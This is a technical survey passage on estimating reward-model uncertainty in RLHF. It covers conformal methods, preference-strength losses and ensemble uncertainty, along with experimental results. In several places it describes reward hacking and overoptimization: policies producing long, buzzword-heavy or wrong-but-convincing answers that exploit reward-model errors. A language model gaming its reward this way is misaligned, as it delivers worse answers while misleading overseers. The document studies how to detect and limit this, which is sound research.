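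During policy training, UARM converts each interval's width into a noise variance. It subtracts the group's average noise variance from the variance of the scores, and treats the remainder as the signal variance. The new advantage is

advantage = [signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)] × (score − group mean) / signal standard deviation

The factor in square brackets is close to 1 for a precise score and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

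Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, and a long answer full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20. The group mean is 9.0, so ordinary GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66.

With these numbers, the score variance is about 43.9. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the long answer and 1 for each of the others, the average noise variance is 25.75, which leaves a signal variance of about 18.2. The long answer's advantage then falls to about +0.40, as intended, but the good answer's also falls, from −0.15 to about −0.22. The group mean is still 9.0 because it gives the unreliable score of 20 full weight. If the mean used the same reliability factors as the advantages, it would be about 6.1, and the good answer would be above it.

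UARM also appears to convert interval width to noise incorrectly. A 90% interval for a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side, so its full width is 3.29 standard deviations. UARM divides the full width by 1.645, which doubles the standard deviation and quadruples the variance. In the example, noise standard deviations of 1, 1, 1 and 10 would become 2, 2, 2 and 20, with an average variance of 103. This exceeds the variance of the scores, so the signal variance would drop to the method's tiny floor value, and all four advantages would be close to zero. Dividing half the width by 1.645 would correct this.

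*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) is one of two later papers that change how the group baseline works. It analyzes a group in which one unreliable answer scores above several tied answers. In a group of four, GRPO gives each tied answer an advantage of −0.58, and reducing the unreliable answer's own advantage afterward does not change this. The paper's method therefore applies the reliability weights when computing the baseline. It judges reliability by comparing two scores for the same answer, and a conformal threshold limits how often it penalizes a trustworthy answer. In training on medical reasoning, an independent judge's score rose from 0.271 to 0.317, and the gap between the training score and the judge's score narrowed from 0.294 to 0.232. That experiment used a fixed reference instead of the conformal threshold, so the gain is not evidence for conformal calibration.

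Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, compare the answers in a group two at a time. With c for the midpoint of an interval, h for half its width and G for the number of answers, the advantage of answer i is

advantage = (1/G) × sum over j of [λ / (h_i + h_j + λ)] × (c_i − c_j)

The constant λ sets how quickly a comparison's weight falls as intervals widen. For the same four answers, with λ at 10 points and 90% intervals, the good answer's advantage rises from −1.0 to about +0.4 points, and the long answer's falls from +11 to about +3.9. These advantages are in points because the method does not divide by the standard deviation. Unlike UARM, which can only shrink or enlarge an advantage, pairwise weighting can also change its sign.

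The UARM experiments do not test any of this, because they involve no policy training. Pan and colleagues ranked test answers by each method's uncertainty, then measured how well the method predicted the ratings of the least uncertain half. The table gives R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
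| No uncertainty estimate (random half) | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Split conformal | 0.378 | 0.609 | 0.866 |
| Weighted conformal | 0.438 | 0.646 | 0.883 |
| Adaptive conformal | 0.476 | 0.678 | 0.905 |
| Best competing method on each dataset | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

UARM did best on all three datasets, but only by a small margin over the best competitor. The results include neither coverage nor interval width. Each method also selected its own half of the answers, so a high value can reflect easier answers. According to the abstract, UARM reduces reward hacking and improves the aligned model. But according to the paper's statement of limitations, broader evaluation of online training remains future work, and severe distribution shift may make the intervals unreliable.

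### Sets for reward differences

Most preference data contain comparisons, not ratings, so there is no observed reward to compare with a prediction. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) first builds conformal sets for the outcome of a comparison, then uses them to infer the reward difference behind it. The method trains a preliminary policy with DPO, uses that policy to give each possible outcome a probability, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the nonconformity score. For a new pair of answers A and B, the conformal set usually contains "A wins", "B wins" or both.

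The method then keeps every reward difference under which the Bradley-Terry model gives the outcome set a probability of at least 1 − γ/α, where γ is the permitted miss rate for outcomes and α is the larger permitted miss rate for reward differences. If the true difference is not kept, the outcome falls outside its set with a probability above γ/α. Since outcomes fall outside their sets at most a share γ of the time, true differences can be missing at most a share α of the time.

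In one experiment with α = 0.30 and γ = 0.04, A's reward had to exceed B's by at least 1.87 if the set contained only "A wins". That difference corresponds to a preference probability of about 87%. The guarantee is sensitive to the preference model. If real preference probabilities differ from the Bradley-Terry model's by an average of four percentage points, the bound on missing differences doubles from 30% to 60%.

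The final policy maximizes the expected log-likelihood of preferences under the least favorable reward difference in each set, which is a form of pessimism. When the set contains only "A wins", this objective is highest when the policy's implied preference for A is 87%, whereas plain DPO keeps raising that preference toward 100%. As long as the policy favors A, the objective is the same as training on a soft label of 87% for A and 13% for B. When the set contains both outcomes, the objective is highest at a 50% preference.

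This caution has a lasting cost. Liu, Xu and colleagues construct a problem in which, with probability at least 1/16, the policy's shortfall is at least

constant × [d / N + (1 − 2γ/α)² × (γ + 1/n)]

where d measures the complexity of the policy class, N is the number of unlabeled pairs used to train the final policy, and n is the number of calibration comparisons. More unlabeled pairs shrink the first term, but the part that contains γ remains even if both N and n grow without limit. In a simulation with known rewards, the average shortfall fell from 0.00057 with 128 pairs to 0.000027 with about a million, by which point it had almost reached its floor. The floor was tiny in that simulation, but more unlabeled data could not lower it.

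In the main language model experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model ranked six answers to each prompt. At matched target coverage, the conformal sets from LatentCP-DPO were on average 2.78% smaller than those from plain DPO. At 80% coverage, both methods' sets were large, containing about 300 of the 720 possible rankings. LatentCP-DPO's pairwise accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for plain DPO.

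A separate test on a smaller model, with 20% of the training labels flipped at random, showed a clearer benefit. Between the fourth and eighth pass through the data, plain DPO's accuracy on clean test labels fell from 57.1% to 54.1%, while LatentCP-DPO's stayed near 57.4%. This is protection against overfitting to noisy labels, not against overoptimization. The settings also gave a soft label of 80%, which exactly matches the 20% flip rate, and the only comparison was with plain DPO, so ordinary soft labels of 80% might have worked as well.

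### Weighting preference pairs

In *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) use conformal sets to decide how much each preference pair should count in training. They argue that a comparison between two unreliable answers carries little information, however confident the annotator is. They judge an answer's reliability by sampling several answers to the same prompt. An answer gets a lower nonconformity score if it appears often among the samples and resembles the most common one.

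They then build two conformal sets, with coverages of 50% and 80%. If both answers in a pair belong to the same set, the pair's weight is the quantile for that set. If they belong to different sets, the weight is the average of the two quantiles. The weight multiplies the pair's loss, either in DPO or in training a reward model for PPO. With a single nonconformity score, the 50% set lies inside the 80% set, but the formula does not specify which set counts for an answer that belongs to both.

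Chen and colleagues tested the method on three language models and three datasets, with GPT-4o as the judge. Average scores rose in all 18 comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.5 points on a 100-point scale over ordinary PPO and by 0.5 to 1.6 points over ordinary DPO. These gains were small, and each calibration set had only 100 examples. Liu, Xu and colleagues adapted the weighting to their ranking data and got a pairwise accuracy of 66.5%, the same as with plain DPO.

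Neither the conformal guarantee nor the experiments address overoptimization. The guarantee covers the sets of answers and does not establish that the weights derived from them are correct. The experiments compare finished models without tracking true and proxy reward during optimization.

### When the policy moves

The proof of coverage fails once the policy changes, because a new answer no longer comes from the same distribution as the calibration answers. If the policy has moved toward answers the reward model scores inaccurately, the new answer's error is more likely to rank high than low among the calibration errors.

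Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured this effect on a robot arm. They used a fixed model that predicts what the robot's camera will show after a movement, and calibrated 90% prediction sets mostly on small movements. They then shifted the test examples toward larger movements, which the model predicts less well. As the shift increased, coverage fell from 90.2% to 81.6%, 69.0% and then 55.0%.

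Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a shift like this. It weights each calibration example by the ratio of its probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one, and takes the threshold from the weighted errors. The new example also gets a weight, and because its error is unknown, the method treats that error as infinite. With weights estimated from data, Mittal and Gupta restored coverage to 90.9% under the largest shift. But these weights were easy to estimate because they depended on a single number, the size of the movement.

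The correction reduces the effective size of the calibration set. Under the largest shift, 500 calibration examples were equivalent to about 73 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights at five made them more even but reduced coverage to 83.8%.

For language models, reweighting can leave too few effective calibration answers. With a large calibration set, the share that remains effective is at most e^(−KL), where KL is the divergence between the new policy and the one that produced the calibration answers. At 5.9 nats, 500 answers would have an effective sample size below two. The interval can also become infinite. If the calibration weights add up to 500, any answer that is more than 56 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one carries over 10% of the total weight, which makes its 90% threshold infinite. An infinite interval correctly reflects the lack of information, but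 it doesn't help a training algorithm rank answers.

Some methods keep the weights manageable by computing them from a summary of each answer. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) uses embeddings (numerical representations of text) and notes that the estimated weights can become highly unbalanced under a large shift. Lee and colleagues summarize each answer with a few judgments from a language model and re-estimate the weights at each training iteration. Across reasoning benchmarks, their method's average accuracy exceeded that of the strongest competing method by a relative 5.2% on familiar tasks and 7.0% on unfamiliar ones. These results compare complete training methods, so they do not isolate the effect of the weights.

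Weighting by a summary also requires a stronger assumption than weighting by the full text, which assumes only that people would rate a given answer the same way whichever policy wrote it. Answers with the same summary must have the same distribution of true quality before and after training. Overoptimization can violate this assumption. If the policy learns to write wrong answers that the judge describes as clear and correct, true quality falls while the summaries stay the same, so the weights cannot correct for the change.

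Adaptive conformal methods follow a moving distribution without estimating weights. They widen the intervals after a miss and narrow them after a success, so that coverage is right over the long run. To detect a miss, they need the true label soon after each prediction. *Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-Level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses recent training data to adjust the limits on how much each answer's probability ratio can influence an update. This requires no separate labelling because every value needed comes from the policy's own probabilities, but the error bound still includes a term for drift between steps. The true reward of a new answer, by contrast, usually requires another human judgment. Pan and colleagues tested the adaptive baseline in their comparison only on ordinary test data, so their results are little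 evidence of how it would perform during training.

### Choosing a policy that keeps the guarantee

Weighting can estimate how a given policy would perform. But a developer who uses the same calibration data to choose among policies tends to pick ones whose risks the data happen to understate. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice part of the calibration. The method starts with a safe policy whose average loss (for example, the rate of false medical claims) is acceptable, and an optimized policy whose loss is unknown.

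The method limits how many times more likely any answer can become than under the safe policy. If the safe policy gives an answer a probability of 1% and the optimized policy gives it 20%, a cap of 5 limits it to 5%, before the method rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The method tries caps from low to high. For each cap, it uses weighted data from the safe policy to estimate the average loss, then adds a worst-case allowance for the next answer. It stops when the total exceeds the developer's tolerance and uses the last cap that stayed within it.

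The average loss of the resulting policy is at most the tolerance plus a term that depends on how much the chosen cap would change if one calibration example were different. With a tolerance of 10%, a maximum loss of 1 and an average relative change of 5%, the bound is 14.5%. The theorem assumes exact weights, which require too much computation in practice, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them. The guarantee again holds only on average over prompts, and it can fail if the kinds of prompts change.

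A cap on probability ratios also blocks the heavy-tailed exploit from the previous section. In that example, a cap of 100 would limit answers with huge reward errors to about one in ten million, instead of 1%. The cap also limits the weights, which keeps more of the calibration data effective. But the developer must be able to observe the loss on the safe policy's answers. In RLHF, this would usually mean asking people which answers are unacceptable. The guarantee would then cover the rate of unacceptable answers, but not the accuracy of individual reward scores.

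Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on choosing training data for regression models and on sequence-design tasks that imitate protein engineering problems. In the second test, a 14-million-parameter language model proposed sequences, and a known function determined whether each was feasible. Without control, over 80% of its proposals became infeasible. Tolerances above 60% kept the optimization stable and found slightly better sequences, because the model wasted fewer attempts. A third experiment used a related method to remove doubtful claims from existing medical answers. None of these experiments involved training a policy against a reward model learned from human preferences.

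## Margins and graded labels tested on held-out preferences

Conformal methods estimate a reward model's errors after training. Before training, developers can also ask annotators how much better the chosen answer is in each comparison. The reward model's loss can then treat a choice marked "much better" differently from one marked "slightly better". Most studies of such losses report how often the reward model ranks held-out pairs correctly. But a reward model can improve on this measure and still have just as many errors that a policy can exploit.

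### Putting strength into the loss

For Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023, annotators marked each chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta subtracted a margin m from the score gap, which is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, before computing the usual loss:

margin loss = −log σ(gap − m)

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a gap into a probability. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta's margins for the four grades as 3, 2, 1 and 0. A pair with a margin of 3 needs a gap three points wider than a pair with no margin to reach the same loss.

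Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiplied the loss by the strength of preference instead, with m at 3 for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better":

scaled loss = −m × log σ(gap)

This has much the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the training data.

A third option, which Apple used for its own language models in 2024, is the soft label. It replaces the recorded choice with a probability p that depends on the grade, such as 95% for the strongest grade and 65% for the weakest:

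soft-label loss = −p × log σ(gap) − (1 − p) × log σ(−gap)

Suppose an annotator gave the top grade, and the reward model already has a gap of 3, which corresponds to a preference of about 95%. The losses then differ widely:

| Loss | Value | Pull on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.049 | 0.047, wider |
| Margin of 3 | 0.693 | 0.500, wider |
| Scaled by 3 | 0.146 | 0.142, wider |
| Soft label of 95% | 0.199 | 0.003, narrower |

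Under the plain loss, this pair has almost no further influence on training. The margin cancels the whole gap, so the loss is the same as if the reward model had scored the two answers equally. This makes the pair's influence about ten times as strong as under the plain loss. The soft-label loss is lowest at a gap of 2.94, so it narrows the gap slightly.

### What a margin does to calibration

A margin makes the reward model overconfident. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and every comparison carries a margin of 1. The plain loss is lowest on average at a gap of 1.39, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts back to 80%. With the margin, labels for A pull the gap g wider and labels for B pull it narrower, and the two balance where

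0.8 × σ(1 − g) = 0.2 × σ(1 + g)

The solution is a gap of about 2.15, which corresponds to a preference of 90%. A true preference of 60% would come out as 68%, and an even split would still come out as 50%.

The margin widens the gap by 81% for the 60% preference and by 55% for the 80% preference, so slight preferences gain influence relative to clear ones. Multiplying every gap by the same constant would have no effect on best-of-n or on GRPO's advantages. For the 80% preference, the optimal policy under the KL-penalized objective with β = 1 would multiply the odds of A against B by 8.6 instead of 4.

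The scaled loss leaves the 80% preference unchanged if everyone gives the same grade. But if the majority marks A as much better and the minority marks B as only slightly better, the weights of 0.8 × 3 and 0.2 × 1 raise the preference to 92%. Soft labels can instead understate the preference. If everyone gives a grade that stands for 85%, the average target is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 71%. A still scores higher than B in all of these cases, so a test of ranking accuracy would not detect either error.

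### Learning the thresholds from data

Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose these margins, weights and probabilities by hand, with no model of how people assign grades. They use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, which learns from the data how large a gap each grade represents. Thresholds divide the possible gaps into intervals, one for each grade, and the probability of a grade at or below level k is

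P(grade ≤ k) = σ(threshold above k − gap)

Suppose the thresholds are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. A score gap of 2 then gives a probability of about 27% for "much better", 35% for "better", 20% for "slightly better" and 11% for a tie. The remaining 8% or so is the probability that an annotator prefers the other answer. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together to make the observed grades more probable.

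This loss can penalize a gap for being too wide. If the annotator marked the answer as slightly better, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1, the middle of that interval, so it favors shrinking a gap of 2. The margin and scaled losses always favor a wider gap for the chosen answer, even for a slight preference.

When the thresholds are learned, a model that fits every training grade can keep lowering the loss by multiplying all scores and thresholds by a larger constant. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on the squared thresholds, which also keeps the scores small.

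### Strength, agreement and missing data

A grade describes how much better one answer is, which often goes together with how far people agree but does not directly measure it. Wang and colleagues collected up to five grades per pair, averaged the three most similar ones and dropped the pair if those three were more than two levels apart. If three annotators marked answer A as much better and two marked answer B as much better, the three most similar grades would be identical. The training label would then be "much better" for A and would not reflect the other two annotators' strong disagreement.

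They also excluded the 22% of pairs whose average grade rounded to zero, usually because annotators disagreed about which answer was better. Together these steps raised a standard measure of agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. By making the labels cleaner, the steps probably help the reward model rank answers, but they also remove much of the evidence about aleatoric uncertainty.

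Neither preference strength nor annotator agreement measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the reward model has learned. The policy's new answers have no grades, so developers need a separate estimate of how far to trust the reward model's scores for them.

A better loss could still reduce overoptimization indirectly, by making the reward model more accurate on the answers the policy produces.

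### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Meta compared reward models for Llama 2 with no margin, small margins from 0 to 1, and large margins from 0 to 3. Overall accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons was 62.5% with no margin, 63.0% with small margins and 62.9% with large ones. On pairs where annotators had marked one answer as significantly better, accuracy was 79.1%, 80.4% and 80.7%, respectively. On pairs with the weakest grade, it was 54.5%, 55.0% and 54.3%. The margins also tended to split the scores into two clusters, which concerned Meta because PPO is sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards. Meta trained its chat models with margin-based reward models, but this test compared only the reward models. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta removed the margin because the improvement had diminished as the amount of data grew.

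Wang and colleagues compared the plain, margin and scaled losses by training 70-billion-parameter models on the same 6,766 graded pairs of answers. They tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer.

| Starting point | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 91.5% | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Model trained to predict helpfulness ratings | 92.7% | 93.0% | 93.7% |

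The scaled loss scored about one percentage point higher than the plain loss from both starting points, while the margin added almost nothing. With this many prompts, each score has a standard error of roughly half a point, so the scaled loss's advantage is plausible but small. The model trained to predict ratings scored 93.0% before any training on comparisons.

Margins did not help in a larger comparison that used no graded labels. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on about 80,000 pairs with each of eight losses. The plain loss did best, at 93.8% on RewardBench. A hinge loss, which stops widening the gap between the two responses' scores once it reaches a fixed margin, scored 93.3%, and a loss that pushes every gap toward the same fixed value scored 92.3%. These margins were the same for every pair, so the experiment does not test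 whether graded labels help.

About 5,000 of the training prompts may have overlapped with the benchmark, but removing them raised the best model's score to 94.3%. After further filtering, unreleased versions reached 96.8%. Liu, Zeng and colleagues did not train a policy, and they write that it is unclear whether such scores reflect overfitting or a better reward signal for RLHF.

Afsharrad and colleagues compared six ways of using grades on three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets with seven-level grades. This gave six results for each loss on RewardBench and six on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark. The averages are:

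| Loss | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, symmetric thresholds | 63.8% | 78.5% |
| Margin | 62.8% | 75.4% |
| Scaled | 62.0% | 76.8% |
| Ordinal, penalty for every threshold on the wrong side | 60.7% | 75.3% |
| Ordinal, asymmetric thresholds | 60.1% | 75.1% |
| Soft label | 59.9% | 73.8% |

With symmetric thresholds, "A much better than B" requires the same gap size as "B much better than A". The symmetric version scored highest in 7 of the 12 comparisons. The asymmetric version learns its thresholds from the same data with the same kind of loss, but it did worse on average than ordinary margins, so learning the thresholds does not by itself explain the gain.

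Random variation may explain some of these differences, since each result comes from a single random seed. In a separate robustness test, the researchers moved training grades up or down by one level. RewardBench accuracy was 84.3% with the original grades, 80.8% with 75% of them altered, and 84.6% with all of them altered. More noise should not improve a reward model by almost four points, so gaps of this size between losses could also be partly due to chance.

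Afsharrad and colleagues left the plain loss out of their main comparison and used it as a baseline only when they examined the size of ranking errors. On RewardBench, the plain model made 433 errors and the symmetric ordinal model made 282. When the plain model ranked a pair wrongly, it scored the worse answer an average of 3.8 points above the better one, compared with 0.5 points for the ordinal model. They interpret the smaller gaps as lower confidence in wrong answers. But the penalty on thresholds also shrinks the ordinal model's scores, and dividing all of a model's scores by eight would shrink its gaps by a similar amount without making it any more cautious. A fair comparison would divide the gap in each error by the same model's typical gap.

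The ordinal model predicted preference strength better. On 448 held-out pairs, it predicted a grade within one level of the annotators' grade 72.5% of the time. The researchers also fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with the other losses, and the best of these reached 48.7%. They did not train a policy, so the effect on overoptimization is unknown.

### Margins without grades

Collecting grades takes extra work, and many preference datasets do not have them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to infer a margin for each pair. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, give larger margins to pairs that the reward model finds hard to tell apart. They measure difficulty by

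difficulty = 0.5 × similarity in meaning + 0.5 × [1 − σ(gap)]

Two answers with a similarity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.2 have a difficulty of 0.68, while two with a similarity of 0.5 and a gap of 3 have a difficulty of 0.27. The method computes the difficulty for every combination of a chosen and a rejected answer in a training batch. It then finds the optimal way to match the chosen answers to the rejected ones, a problem known as optimal transport, and uses the matching to combine the difficulties into a margin for each pair.

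This reverses Meta's rule, which gave the clearest preferences the largest margins. A pair may be hard to tell apart because people disagree about it, and a larger margin then raises the reward model's confidence where it should stay low.

A 2-billion-parameter reward model trained on 40,000 pairs scored 74.1% on RewardBench, compared with 64.5% for the plain loss and 66.1% for a fixed margin of 1. The baseline figures came from an earlier paper. In a separate test with 20% label noise, average accuracy on three other test sets was 76.2%, compared with 72.4% for the plain loss.

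The act-adaptive margin in *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction. The reward model scores role-playing dialogue and can still generate text. The margin is the model's log-probability for the chosen answer minus its log-probability for the rejected one, so it is largest where the model is already much more likely to generate the chosen answer. The formula sums log-probabilities over all the words, so a rejected answer can also increase the margin merely by being long.

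Agreement with human labels was 68.6% for consistency with a character's background and 66.4% for the character's appeal, compared with 56.5% and 55.1% for the plain loss. Part of this gain came from an extra loss term that preserves the model's writing ability, but without that term the margin still raised agreement by 8.5 and 6.4 percentage points. Two opposite rules both improved accuracy, which suggests that the gains may not depend on margins measuring the true strength of preference.

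Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, collect a different kind of label. An annotator looks at two comparisons and says which preference is stronger. The current gap of the weaker pair then becomes the margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(gap of stronger pair − gap of weaker pair)

If the gaps are 1.5 and 0.9, the loss is 0.44. Training treats the weaker pair's gap as fixed, because otherwise it could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The researchers apply this loss in DPO, where the gap comes from the policy's own probabilities.

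Researchers tested two ways of choosing which comparisons to label. The first pairs comparisons at random, so strong preferences appear most often as the stronger member of a pair. The second makes every comparison the stronger member equally often. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the second method raised held-out accuracy to 80.0%, compared with 71.2% for plain DPO and 71.1% for random pairing. But when they replaced the strength labels with uninformative ones, the second method's accuracy rose slightly. They conclude that its gain may come mainly from the choice of training pairs rather than from information about strength.

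Preference strength can also be inferred from data that annotators produce without extra effort. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signals such as response time, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Some people are generally faster than others, so the method compares response times only within a group, such as one annotator's choices. If an annotator made three choices in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, training favors scores that put the chosen response ahead in all three pairs, with the widest gap in the first pair and the narrowest in the third. For a group with a single comparison, the loss is the same as the plain one.

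In simulations with known true rewards, Kaufmann and colleagues' method matched the accuracy and strength estimates of the plain loss using 61% to 83% of the data. Randomly reordering the response times removed this advantage, which shows that the advantage came from the strength signal. The simulations did not include policy training or measure overoptimization.

### From ranking accuracy to policies

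Differences in accuracy often don't lead to differences in the policy's performance. Wang and colleagues also trained policies with DPO, using the plain, margin and scaled losses. On Arena Hard, a benchmark where a language model judges responses to difficult prompts, the three policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with 95% confidence intervals of almost three points on each side. The differences on their other two benchmarks were also small.

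They then used their best reward model, trained with the scaled loss, for reinforcement learning. With REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, the policy's Arena Hard score rose from 55.7 to 85.0, and its answers became 27% longer. The main runs used only this reward model, so their results cannot establish whether the scaled loss contributed to the gain or made the policy less prone to exploit the reward model's errors.

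In Chittepu and colleagues' experiment, a less accurate model produced better answers than the most accurate one. A larger reward model judged each policy's answers against those of plain DPO. The version with the highest held-out accuracy, 80.0%, won 57.8% of the time, while the random-pairing version, with 71.1% accuracy, won 62.4%. Margins based on the dataset's own numerical scores gave a similar win rate, 61.3%. In another experiment, which used strength labels from GPT-4.1, the scaled loss had the highest accuracy, 64.0%, but won only 50.7% of the time, compared with 62.2% for random pairing. The researchers suggest that learning to rank weak, noisy preferences interfered with learning to rank strong ones.

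Fang and colleagues found that accuracy and answer quality improved together. They used their reward models to choose training pairs for DPO, then scored the resulting policies on a role-playing benchmark. For a 32-billion-parameter policy, the average score rose from 3.31 to 3.51 with plain-loss rewards and to 3.73 with the act-adaptive margin. Like the other DPO experiments, this one compared finished policies. It did not track proxy and true reward during training, so it cannot show whether the margin delayed overoptimization or gave better labels from the start.

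Li and colleagues measured overoptimization by drawing up to 405 answers to each of 300 prompts, selecting the best according to each proxy reward model, and scoring it with a 27-billion-parameter gold model. With answers from a 7-billion-parameter policy, the gold scores for several baselines leveled off or declined once the KL divergence passed about 2 nats. With the APLOT reward model, the gold score kept rising up to 5 nats, the end of the test. In a separate experiment, a policy trained with PPO using an APLOT reward model averaged 58.6% on nine standard benchmarks, compared with 56.9% for a policy trained with an existing Skywork reward model. That experiment did not compare proxy and gold rewards.

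The best-of-n result is encouraging, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues had trained the gold model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, on the Skywork preference data. The proxies were trained on 40,000 pairs from the same collection, so the gold model may share their errors and fail to reveal them. The test stopped at 5 nats, whereas Gao and colleagues continued to about 10. APLOT also had higher validation accuracy than the baselines in a related experiment on the same data, so its advantage may come from a more accurate reward model overall. Comparing reward models with equal held-out accuracy would show whether the margins themselves make a difference.

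## Do uncertainty estimates track a reward model's mistakes?

To judge how far to trust a reward model's score for a new answer, a developer needs an uncertainty estimate that tends to be large when the score is wrong. Several methods produce uncertainty estimates with little compute. Researchers have tested them mostly on fixed sets of answers, where the estimates were often only weakly related to the reward model's errors.

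### Computing the estimates

A reward model turns a prompt and an answer into an embedding, z, which a small output layer called a head turns into a score. The simplest way to estimate uncertainty is to train several heads from different random starting weights and take the standard deviation of their scores. If five heads score one answer 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.4, the mean is 2.1 and the standard deviation is 0.22. If they score another answer 0.1, 1.2, 2.1, 3.0 and 4.1, the mean is still 2.1 but the standard deviation is 1.55.

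The heads all take the same embedding as input, so their scores cannot differ because of anything the embedding leaves out. The members of an adapter ensemble can vary more because each produces its own embedding. Each member adds small trainable matrices to the language model's layers while the original weights stay fixed, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). However, scoring an answer requires a separate pass through the model for each member.

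Dropout gets several scores from a single trained model. It switches off a random selection of the embedding's coordinates, scores the answer, and repeats this with other random selections. The standard deviation of the scores is again the uncertainty estimate. Its size depends partly on the share of coordinates switched off, which the developer chooses.

The Bayesian linear head needs no repeated scoring. Its score is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, and the method starts from a normal distribution over the possible weights, centered on zero. Each comparison narrows this distribution. A standard approximation gives the weights a posterior covariance of H⁻¹, where

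H = λI + sum over comparisons of w × (z_chosen − z_rejected)(z_chosen − z_rejected)'

Here λ is the strength of the starting assumption, I is the identity matrix, and w is p(1 − p), with p the predicted probability of the recorded choice. The uncertainty of an answer's score is then

u = √(z'H⁻¹z)

Suppose the embedding has only two coordinates, one for how practical the advice is and one for how many court cases it cites. In each of the 99 training comparisons, the answers differ by one unit in practicality and cite the same number of cases. With λ = 1 and every w set to 1, H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A familiar answer with z = (1, 0) has an uncertainty of √(1/100), or 0.1, and an unfamiliar one with z = (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1.0. Another 99 comparisons about practicality would lower the familiar answer's uncertainty to 0.07 and leave the unfamiliar answer's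 unchanged. Three comparisons about citations would lower the unfamiliar answer's uncertainty to 0.5.

Setting every w to 1 is a common shortcut that reduces the computation needed to update H. But w is never above 1/4, so the correct uncertainty of the familiar answer is at least 0.2. The shortcut also makes u independent of the labels, so 99 comparisons narrow the distribution by the same amount whether the annotators all agreed or split evenly. The method can detect unfamiliarity only if the embedding represents it. If the language model mapped an answer full of invented court cases to the embedding (1, 0), the answer's uncertainty would be 0.1.

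### Offsets that no comparison can reveal

As the first section noted, adding ten points to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, states more generally that the added amount can differ from prompt to prompt without changing these probabilities. The training loss therefore cannot determine this amount, which may differ between members of an ensemble.

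Take the sponge and the pipe from the riddle, and three reward models:

| Model | Sponge | Pipe | Gap | Preference for sponge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 2 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 3 | −0.9 | −2.3 | 1.4 | 80% |

The models agree completely about the comparison, but each answer's score has a standard deviation of 3.0. With an interval of two standard deviations around each mean score, the preference for the sponge could range from almost 0% to almost 100%. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, point out that even infinite data would not remove the ambiguity, so a large spread may reflect real uncertainty or just different but equivalent solutions.

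The Bayesian linear head has the same problem. If the embedding had a third coordinate that depended only on the prompt, both answers in each comparison would have the same value for it, so the comparisons would provide no information about that coordinate's weight. If that value were 2, the familiar answer's uncertainty would rise from 0.1 to 2.00 and the unfamiliar answer's from 1.0 to 2.24, making the two answers look almost equally uncertain.

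The offsets do no harm in policy training. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) shows that, for one family of policy updates, shifting all rewards for a prompt by a constant does not change the update. GRPO also removes such a shift when it subtracts the group mean. A penalty based on the spread is less safe. Suppose the members' offsets have a standard deviation of 3, and their other disagreements have a standard deviation of 0.1 for one answer and 1.0 for another. If the two sources are uncorrelated, the variances are 9.01 and 10.00, and subtracting the group mean of the penalty removes the shared 9. But with only five members, a chance correlation of 0.5 between the two sources is common, and it would raise the second answer's variance by 3, about three times the real difference between the answers' variances.

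One remedy is to center the rewards during training. *RewardUQ* adds a term to each head's loss that is proportional to (r_chosen + r_rejected)², which pushes the two scores in a pair toward a sum of zero. All three models in the table would then score the sponge about 0.7 and the pipe about −0.7. The paper describes this step as crucial and often overlooked, although the best settings found in its own search leave the term off for three of ten base models. Centering on the training pairs doesn't guarantee that the members will share an offset on new prompts.

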